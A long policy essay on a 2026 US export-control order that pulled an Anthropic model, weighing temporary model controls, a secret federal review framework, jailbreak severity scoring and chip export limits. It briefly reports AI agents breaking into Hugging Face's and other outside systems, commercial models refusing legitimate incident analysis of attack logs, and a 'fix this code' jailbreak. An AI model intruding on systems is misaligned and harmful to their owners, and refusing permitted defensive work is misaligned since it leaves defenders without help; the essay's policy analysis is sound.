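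Downloading a model also doesn't give someone the hardware to run it. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, but according to Commey the company recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that far fewer people could run a model like Mythos than could download it. This is true of private copies, but a novice can rent a model that someone else runs. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights. A company that rents out a model can watch for misuse, but it may not.

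The official justification for the June order fits poorly with this argument. Lutnick said he was worried about foreign military-intelligence users, but they have the most ways to get a substitute, so the order would probably delay them the least. An order on one model is better suited to delaying novices and ordinary criminals.

### When the delay is worth its cost

A temporary control pays if

harm avoided during the window + harm prevented later by defences built in it > cost of the control

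An attack delayed from July to December does not count as avoided, and officials should not credit the control with a defence that would have been ready just as early without it. They also have to judge the control against what attackers could actually have done with the model in its absence. Before the June order, most people could reach Fable 5 only through its safeguards, so the order held back only those who could get past them.

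Even a temporary control disrupts ordinary users' work, takes tools away from defenders and has to be enforced. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses nuclear weapons as a warning about enforcement. Governments have needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation to limit their spread, although enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can look for. An 18-day order to one company is far less burdensome, but a government that wants to issue one for every new model has to account for the lost work, the lost tools and the enforcement each time.

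How much a temporary control helps depends heavily on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The government restricts the model but lets defenders keep using it, and attackers get an equal substitute after five months. If defenders fix 150 flaws a month, 250 remain when the substitute arrives. If they fix 20 a month, 900 remain. At that rate, they would need more than three years from the start of the restriction to get down to 250, which is longer than any of the critics' estimates of how soon other models catch up.

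Suppose also that attackers exploit any open flaw soon after they get the tool. Without the control, they could have used all 1,000. The control therefore protects people from 750 flaws in the fast case and 100 in the slow one, with the same burden in both. This count doesn't reflect how serious each flaw is. An attacker may need only one flaw to get into a hospital, so the order in which defenders fix flaws can matter as much as their speed.

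Nobody knows in advance how long a window will last. Commey deals with this by treating it as a race between two random events, defenders putting a protection in place and an adversary getting a substitute. The paper is about when a laboratory should publish a model's weights, but the same race takes place during a government control that lets selected defenders in. If defenders need 1/μ years on average, adversaries need 1/λ years on average, and the restriction is due to end after τ years, the chance that the defenders finish in time is

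μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, the defenders need two years on average, the adversary needs three months, and the restriction lasts one year. The defenders finish in time in about 11% of cases, and even a restriction that never ended would raise this only to 11.1%. But if the defenders also needed only three months on average, they would have about an even chance. Commey chose the numbers for illustration, and the formula assumes that neither side gets more likely to finish as time passes, which is unrealistic for a planned patching programme. The comparison still shows why officials should care more about speeding up the defenders than about prolonging the restriction.

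A fixed date is therefore a poor rule for ending a control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model too dangerous to release in one year can be acceptable in another, depending on how much harm society can absorb by then. Commey suggests tying release to work that people can check, such as tested patches and the number of important systems they protect.

### Objections to buying time

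Defenders may still be fixing the flaws one model found when the next model arrives. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* describes the flaws reported through Project Glasswing as the first of many large waves that may come in quick succession. To extend the invented example, suppose that a stronger model finds another 500 serious flaws every four months. Defenders who fix 150 a month can fix 600 in that time and slowly catch up, while those who fix 20 a month fix only 80 and fall further behind with every model, however many controls the government imposes.

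Some defences, though, protect against more than one flaw. Mogull points to Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because of protections that Linux developers had added over many years. It did succeed with attacks by someone who already had limited access to the machine. Such protections can work against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they may still help when the next model comes out. The result does not show how well they would hold up against models stronger than Mythos Preview.

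Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, or a new technique may suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She would still rather use the buffers we get to prepare than tightly restrict access. Slow preparation does not seem like a reason to do none, but it does weaken the case for accepting serious drawbacks in return for a short delay.

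A delay can reduce harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because some harm accumulates month by month. If a criminal gang would use a new tool to attack ten hospitals a month for as long as it had the tool, getting it five months later means 50 fewer attacks, provided the gang does not make up for lost time afterwards. The objection that a delay without a plan only postpones the harm is right for other attacks. A spy agency that wants one particular database will steal it in December instead of July, and the owner is no better off unless someone has secured it in the meantime.

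Most defenders of temporary controls want more than that, but they can't be sure of getting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that efforts to make society more resilient to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Mogull compares the situation with the year 2000 problem, when programmers had to correct old software that stored years as two digits. Mogull thinks that effort worked because people treated it as a system-wide problem with a hard deadline and put national resources behind it. An AI control has no such deadline, because nobody can say in advance when an open-weight model will catch up. A government could set its own, for example by telling hospitals and power companies to prepare for an equally capable open-weight model within four months.

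Critics' most serious objection is that restricting a model slows defenders more than attackers. Commey shows that this happens whenever attackers get substitutes faster than defenders do, for instance because they are willing to steal a model's weights or buy access through a shady intermediary. If the adversary had a substitute all along, the only possible justification for the control is that it prevents misuse by other people.

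An incident in July 2026 shows how a restriction can hinder defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Commey, its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. A hospital without the staff to run its own model could not have done the same. The refusals came from company safeguards, not a government order, and a single case cannot show how often this happens.

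Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers already have capable open-weight models and avoid relying on closed ones, where the developer's staff can spot and block them. Saxe concludes that companies should offer their best cyber abilities widely, with monitoring. If Saxe is right about what attackers use, restricting a closed model achieves little. The argument is weaker for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, because an attacker who wants them might accept the risk of being caught.

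A control that gives defenders access avoids much of this problem, and even Schneier called early access for the largest software makers "sensible" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). But a list of trusted users will always leave out people who need the model, such as the volunteer who maintains a small but essential piece of software. When Commey simulated different policies, keeping a model under control did best where casual misuse would be severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes. It was the best policy in 8% of cases with a narrow range of inputs and 32% with a wide one. These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions and are not estimates of how often a control would work in the real world. Nobody has yet measured how fast attackers get substitutes or how fast defenders turn access into protection, the two speeds that matter most.

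### Which defences can be ready in time

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* divides software security into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and getting the patch to everyone who needs it. AI has sped up detection the most. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that the later steps now limit how quickly flaws are fixed, and notes that some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A control gives the people doing this work more time, though not more staff.

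Some of the work can be done in a few months. Makers of browsers and phones employ their own security engineers and can send a patch to most users automatically. Mogull would have an organisation first list all the software it runs, then speed up patching, and then divide its network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Within a few months, a well-run company can probably make the list and require a second proof of identity at login. Dividing up a large network takes longer, but the company can isolate its most exposed machines first. It can also keep a vetted model of its own ready for emergencies, as Hugging Face recommended after the break-in.

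Other weaknesses will outlast any delay that a control is likely to provide. Mogull names decades of custom software written for single companies, home routers that nobody will ever update, and the computers that run factories and power plants. Fixing the code is often easier than getting the fix installed, because tens of thousands of organisations install patches too slowly, cannot install them, or do not know what software they are running. The owner of a device that no longer gets updates has to replace it or cut it off from the network, and cutting it off is usually quicker.

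A few months' delay allows less preparation against a pandemic than against hackers. Toner's suggestions for biology include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. Governments could buy equipment fairly quickly and might extend existing checks on DNA orders within a year, but new vaccines take much longer. The delay could still be more valuable against a pandemic overall, because a pandemic can do far greater damage and nobody can recall a virus once it has spread.

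Institutions can be as slow to change as technology. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. A short control is probably best used for work that somebody already has the plan, money and authority to start. In June, an official said the models had to stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government hardened its own systems. A few weeks was enough time to apply urgent patches and isolate the most exposed machines, but not to replace old systems that nobody can patch.

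## The case that a control matters for the precedent it sets

A control can change how officials and developers handle the next model even if it delays nobody. In the week after the June order, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* argued that the precedents the order set could reach far beyond the quarrel with Anthropic.

### How a control can outlast its target

A control sets a legal precedent by showing that officials can use an existing power in a new way, although only a court can settle whether that use is lawful. Lutnick used export law to take a commercial model off the market, and Anthropic complied the same day. A later Commerce Secretary can use the letter Lutnick sent as a template.

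A control sets an institutional precedent if it leaves behind people who can test models, contacts between agencies and companies, and agreed steps for an emergency. It creates an expectation if developers and their customers start planning for the possibility that a model will be blocked. For instance, a developer might show officials a model before announcing it.

One of these effects can survive without the others. A judge could reject the legal theory behind the June order, and developers might still consult Washington first, because losing a model for two weeks is expensive even for a company that later wins in court.

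Later cooperation supports the precedent argument only if it would not have happened without the order. It might have happened anyway, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before June, and the President had already ordered a system of early review.

### The voluntary review system

In May, the President called off the signing of an executive order, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The draft that Gizmodo obtained would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before their wider release. The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to 30 days.

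Under that order, officials from several agencies write a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Press accounts often mistakenly count the 30 days back from public release.

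The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That affects what kind of institution develops from the system. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks but rarely explains its decisions in public.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, which critics said amounted to a licensing system. The requirement does not legally conflict with the order, because the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and Lutnick relied on export law.

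Developers can therefore skip the voluntary review, but doing so may not be safe. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to "de facto mandatory", because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Anthropic order gave developers an example of such scrutiny, and its most important effect may be that it added a threat to a voluntary system.

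The detailed framework was due by 1 August. On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration decided not to publish the framework.

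Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

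By September even the companies involved were working partly from memory, because officials had let them comment on a draft but not scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model caused harm. That gap mattered because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into outside systems three times.

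The text of the review framework was still secret in the autumn. On 29 September the White House announced a second executive order, on "super intelligence", along with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later, Conner (2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

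Agencies can follow a secret framework, but a new company cannot learn from it and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it equally. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the text. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

The framework excludes open models, the substitutes that critics of the June order worry about most, and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

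### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company affected. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked it to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small, government-approved group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

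The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The public got the models on 9 July, 13 days later.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its choice as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. But in a statement that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

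The Information called staggered releases a "new normal" for AI companies after the showdown with Anthropic. One of its sources recalled Altman telling staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. We would expect a chief executive to reason this way if a block seemed possible. Still, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April without an order, and the June executive order already provided for early release to trusted partners. The Anthropic order probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, but there is no evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have refused.

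Officials seem to have handled this case better. They asked before the launch, so nobody lost a model they were already using, and some companies had access throughout. But they approved customers one at a time, which suggests they were still improvising.

Customers have begun to plan for a block too. The research firm Gartner told its clients that the June order was the first by a government to cut off an AI model already in use, and that it probably would not be the last. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out where they had built such models into their own tools, whether they needed to check users' nationality, and how they would keep working without them. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of "the risk of export controls".

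### Anthropic's commitments and a scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic made four commitments when it got its models back. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help the testers. It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research. And it will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

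Anthropic says these commitments partly reflect work it was already doing. It didn't specify the length of the early access, the amount of computing power, or who decides whether a model advances far enough to qualify. No law sets out the terms either. But the commitments have more force than an ordinary corporate promise, because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them.

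The commitment to share information could be useful however the legal dispute ends. Anthropic promised to join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order set up, where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to patch first. Defenders can still use the clearinghouse after any control has ended.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

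- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth measures how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little human effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's finding shows how the scores might differ. It would score close to zero on capability gain and probably low on weaponisation, because the researchers needed several manual steps to get working scripts. But "fix this code" is easy to discover and repeat, so a government that looked only at discoverability might be alarmed by a finding it would probably not act on if it looked at capability gain.

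Anthropic's proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores or what total should lead a government to act. The companies writing it also have an interest in a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor. Still, a shared scale would have improved the June dispute, because both sides would have had to say which criterion they disagreed about. If government testers did the scoring, the scale could become the most useful result of the order.

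### Whether the United States has restricted another model

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Commerce had sent another developer an order like the one to Anthropic. "Is informed" letters are private, so a narrow one might have gone unnoticed, but people would have noticed an order that shut down a widely used model. The known interventions since June have been requests and reviews. Google, for example, said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

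The most revealing case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines a model at that level as one that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That capability is far beyond what Amazon got from Fable 5.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests and began with a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also kept the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. OpenAI presented the slowdown as its own decision. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that on launch day the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos. That ban, however, covers only the military's use of the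 model.

A supporter of the June precedent could say that Commerce needs no second order because developers now cooperate, while a critic could say that the order was a one-off against a company the administration disliked. The public record fits both accounts. If a developer refused a government request, that would help show which is right, but no company is known to have refused one since June.

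Commerce has not clearly turned the legal theory in the Anthropic letter into a general rule either. In November it issued a long regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but the restrictions in its summary concern chips, chip factories and data centres rather than the use of a model over the internet. Commerce also gave the public 60 days to comment on that regulation, but never invited comment on the letter.

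### The argument for a practised power

On the favourable reading, an order restricting a model can be useful even if it turns out to be unnecessary, because it can give officials practice and expose faults in their procedures. A developer may one day release a model that really is too dangerous. Officials would then have to test it, decide quickly, tell the company what to do and keep essential users supplied, and they would do this badly if they had never tried it.

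Officials did learn some practical lessons in June. An order about foreigners can shut everyone out. Officials also took two weeks to approve a list of trusted organisations, which they could have ready next time. The request to OpenAI avoided both problems because it was made before launch, with partners already chosen.

In a June essay, shortly before the order hit Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding tests before release, like those the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, and for a government power to stop unsafe models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the essay as a reversal of Anthropic's earlier position and says the administration then used "exactly that authority" on the company. That description is too generous to the administration, because a drug regulator applies published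 requirements to every manufacturer, whereas Commerce sent one company a letter without specific evidence.

In its statement of 12 June, the day it lost its models, Anthropic still held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order met none of these principles.

Amodei's support is somewhat more credible because his own company would be subject to the power. But his company is large and could afford the tests more easily than a small rival, so independent support matters. Graylin and Rosenwasser, of Stanford and the consultancy Four Corners Analysis, favour confident regulation at home but reject export controls on deployed models. Forlini quotes a post by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says that "secret, voluntary rules" are not good enough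 for such an important technology. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, but wants a predictable process if they do.

Independent people therefore support clear rules, and some support a power to block. But it is hard to find any who defend the June order as a good way to establish that power. The argument that controls give officials practice is reasonable, but it also depends on officials keeping and sharing what they learned. A framework that companies have to remember, with responsibility spread over several offices, is a poor way to preserve and share those lessons.

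### Arbitrary use and free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks the precedent is dangerous because officials can use such a power to punish a company they dislike. It connects the June order to the Pentagon's earlier "supply chain risk" label, which it calls unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's limits on military use. A court issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's sanctions, which the EFF estimates would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars.

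The injunction concerns the Pentagon, so it does not prove that Commerce had the same motive. EFF also wrongly describes the export controls as part of an executive order. Its stronger argument is that the government left other developers' models with similar abilities under a light, voluntary system while it put Anthropic's under export control. The later request to OpenAI reduces that difference but does not remove it, because OpenAI could negotiate before its launch and faced no threat of criminal penalties.

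A senior official told Lawrence that Anthropic's reaction to the reported weakness had damaged the government's trust. The complaint is understandable, since officials have to rely on developers for information. But if a company's attitude determines whether its model stays on the market, companies with equally risky models can get very different treatment.

Anthropic objects to the standard itself. It says every safeguard now in use is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model whenever someone found one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That reasoning holds if the government applies the rule to every developer, but the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra show that it has not. The more realistic danger is that officials can choose which developer to punish, because every developer fails the standard.

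EFF also objects on free speech grounds. In lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, it helped establish that the First Amendment protects software code, and it thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because publishing weights resembles publishing code, and is less exact for a closed model such as Fable 5. But users still get information from a closed model, and the order effectively cut off Americans as well as foreigners.

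EFF accepts that the cyber risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules, as long as the rules respond to real risks, burden the public no more than necessary and treat companies evenly.

### What a statute could fix

Congress could answer many of these objections with a statute that sets clear standards. The statute could let an agency block a model only if testing shows that, with its safeguards in place, the model gives attackers substantially more help than the tools they already have. The agency would have to show the developer its evidence and allow time for a fix, except in an emergency. A judge could review the decision, and the same standards would apply to every developer.

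Under such a law, Amazon's finding alone would probably not have justified the June order, because weaker models could do the same tasks. An official worried about a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have needed evidence that one existed or was likely soon. Anthropic would also have much less reason to fear a general halt, since a minor jailbreak would no longer be enough to justify an order.

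Some problems would remain under a statute. It could not override the First Amendment, and hostile officials could abuse even a clear law, although a written record would make the abuse easier to prove. Congress could regulate American open-weight models before publication, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. Parts of the tests may also have to stay secret, because developers could train a model to do well on questions they had seen. The agency could publish its criteria and keep the questions classified.

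Congress has proposals to start from. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. That same week, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan presented their bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want federal rules, which removes one common obstacle, though each will prefer rules that suit its own products.

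### Standing powers in Europe and China

The European Union already has statutory power over individual models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

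These rules differ from the June order in ways relevant to EFF's and Anthropic's objections. Developers can read their duties in advance, the Commission can evaluate a model and discuss remedies before acting, and courts can review its fines. The rules also cover the most capable open-weight models, although a recall cannot erase copies already downloaded. The Commission is not known to have forced a model off the market yet, so it is unclear how quickly it would act in an emergency.

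In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. The agency can also fine or suspend providers. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review before deployment can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

Chinese developers have kept advancing under China's review system, which is evidence that routine review need not stop progress. There is little evidence about whether the system makes the world safer from cyberattacks. Much of it is about controlling political content, and the number of filings does not show that reviewers catch dangerous abilities. The system also did not keep Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download.

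### Does a bad precedent help or hinder a later law?

A badly designed order can strengthen the case for a better law. Before June, a government recall of a commercial AI model was hypothetical. Afterwards, Anthropic could describe exactly what it thought was missing, and a group of senators asked for a predictable process based on statute. Agencies and developers also have early access, shared testing and a draft jailbreak scale that a law could adopt.

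The order may equally have reduced the pressure to legislate. Officials who can get cooperation by asking, and can send an export-control letter if that fails, have little reason to accept a law that imposes deadlines and judicial review. The large developers know the officials and have seen the framework, so they may prefer it to a law that smaller rivals would help to shape. A power that looks like a way to attack one company is also harder to defend in Congress, even to members who think dangerous models exist.

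Events since June fit the pessimistic view somewhat better. The administration kept its framework secret, then announced another executive order and an industry accord, and the senators did not get the statute they had requested. The June order does not fully explain this, because the President had already rejected mandatory licensing, but an informal arrangement can become routine in six months.

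The courts could still change this, but Legion LegalTech's lawsuit may be moot now that Lutnick has withdrawn the order. If so, the theory that using a model over the internet is an export remains untested, and a future Secretary can threaten to use it again. A ruling against that theory would do more to encourage a later law, because the government would then need Congress to authorize any repeat of the June order.

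## The case for controlling something broader than one model

Even a good statute on dangerous models would deal with them one at a time, while AI capabilities in general kept rising. Some critics of the June order therefore want governments to limit the chips that developers train on, regulate the companies, strengthen likely targets of attack, or slow AI development as a whole instead.

### Why one model may be the wrong target

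Both Toner and Pilz et al. pointed out that matching any given model gets cheaper every year. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that even a developer who keeps spending more on computing will end up with only a small lead over "meek" models, which people train or run on a small budget.

They measure the lead in training loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as the number of operations used in training, C, goes up:

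loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing removes the 1.7. Ten times as much computing cuts the other term by about 30%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by about 30% again, so each step takes far more computing than the last and reduces the term by less.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000. Chips improve, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year. Training methods improve too, which has the same effect as multiplying the operations by another 2.8. Both developers get these gains, which together come to a factor of 3.92. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold every year, so its effective computing grows 14-fold. After t years the difference between their losses is

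gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the 10^20 or so operations that $1,000 buys at the start. With these figures the gap widens for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending some 336,000 times as much.

The leader's head start in time keeps growing, though. In the same equations, the $1,000 developer reaches the leader's second-year level after nearly four years and its fifth-year level after nearly ten. A control on the leading model would therefore delay such a developer by a growing amount of time, even though it would withhold less and less. Real open-weight developers spend far more than $1,000 and keep raising their budgets, so their delay is much shorter.

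Most attackers will run a model rather than train one, and the paper predicts much faster convergence for running models than for training them. The price of a given level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, so someone with a fixed budget can soon afford to run the best model. But this holds only if someone sells or gives them the model, which a control on a closed model prevents.

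The evidence is mixed on whether cheap or small models are catching up with the best ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model and the best cheap model had narrowed by 2025. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing.

The main assumption is that models keep learning from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens when developers train models on their own synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They also warn that a tiny difference in loss can matter a lot in a contest against an opponent. Long tasks magnify small differences too. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, compared with about 11% for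 a model that is right 80% of the time. A cyberattack is a long task against an opponent, so the paper is better evidence that a given level of ability becomes cheap than that the leaders will lose their advantage in hacking.

The paper's advice to governments resembles Toner's. It recommends using the "governance window", the years in which a few large organisations are far ahead, to write narrow rules and work out safety procedures. It adds that a small group can accumulate power during the same years.

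The second paper is about abilities that people add to a model after its developer finishes training it. In June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, called these "non-model gains" and described three kinds. Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer on each question. Systems gain comes from the harness, tools and further training for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from something the developer lacks, such as secret data on software flaws or a government laboratory's expertise.

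Some of their examples involve large gains in performance. A small open-weight model from Alibaba performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it used a new way of combining many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times more text while it worked. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that gave a language model a debugger and a code browser, was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also cite work in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have.

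Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from large numbers of agents interacting. A developer cannot anticipate all of these gains when it tests a model before release. The researchers suggest that testers assess what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. They also want developers to retest released models whenever somebody discovers a better harness.

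The paper uses "model-level governance" for any measure based on what a model can do, including ordinary safety testing, so its criticism applies to much more than orders like Lutnick's. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models. But they do not want to abolish model-level rules, which they expect to remain important for years.

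### Computing power

Chip controls limit access to something every developer needs, whatever model it is training. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make well, so a government can count and license them far more easily than it can control an algorithm.

The controls had a large gap until this autumn, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) issued its November rule on remote access to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,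 where BIS feared that buyers would divert the chips.

Critics say the policy has already failed. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models. Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the controls contributed to this rise by forcing Chinese developers to build cheaper models, which they then gave away.

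Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is reportedly widespread and developers can improve their models with better algorithms. DeepSeek, for example, used better memory management and synthetic data to build a highly competitive model. Chatham House accepts, however, that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have.

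That limit seems severe. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud, and estimates about an eighth of the world total. The difference between the two estimates shows how much rented and smuggled chips matter.

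China cannot easily make up the shortfall at home. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* says the Chinese manufacturer SMIC pays an estimated 40 to 50% more than its Taiwanese rival TSMC to make comparable chips, and reportedly only about a third as many work. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will have about an eleventh of Nvidia's supply of the fast memory these chips need, and will get about a ninth as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two fractions puts Huawei's output at roughly 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

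Both camps cite the efficiency of Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat it as a sign that the controls backfired. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese companies turned to clever engineering because they could not get enough chips, which suggests that the controls hurt them. Both could be right. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been if companies had had more chips and less pressure to use them efficiently. The OpenRouter figures do not help much, since people also choose a model because it is cheap or because the US government cannot cut off access to it.

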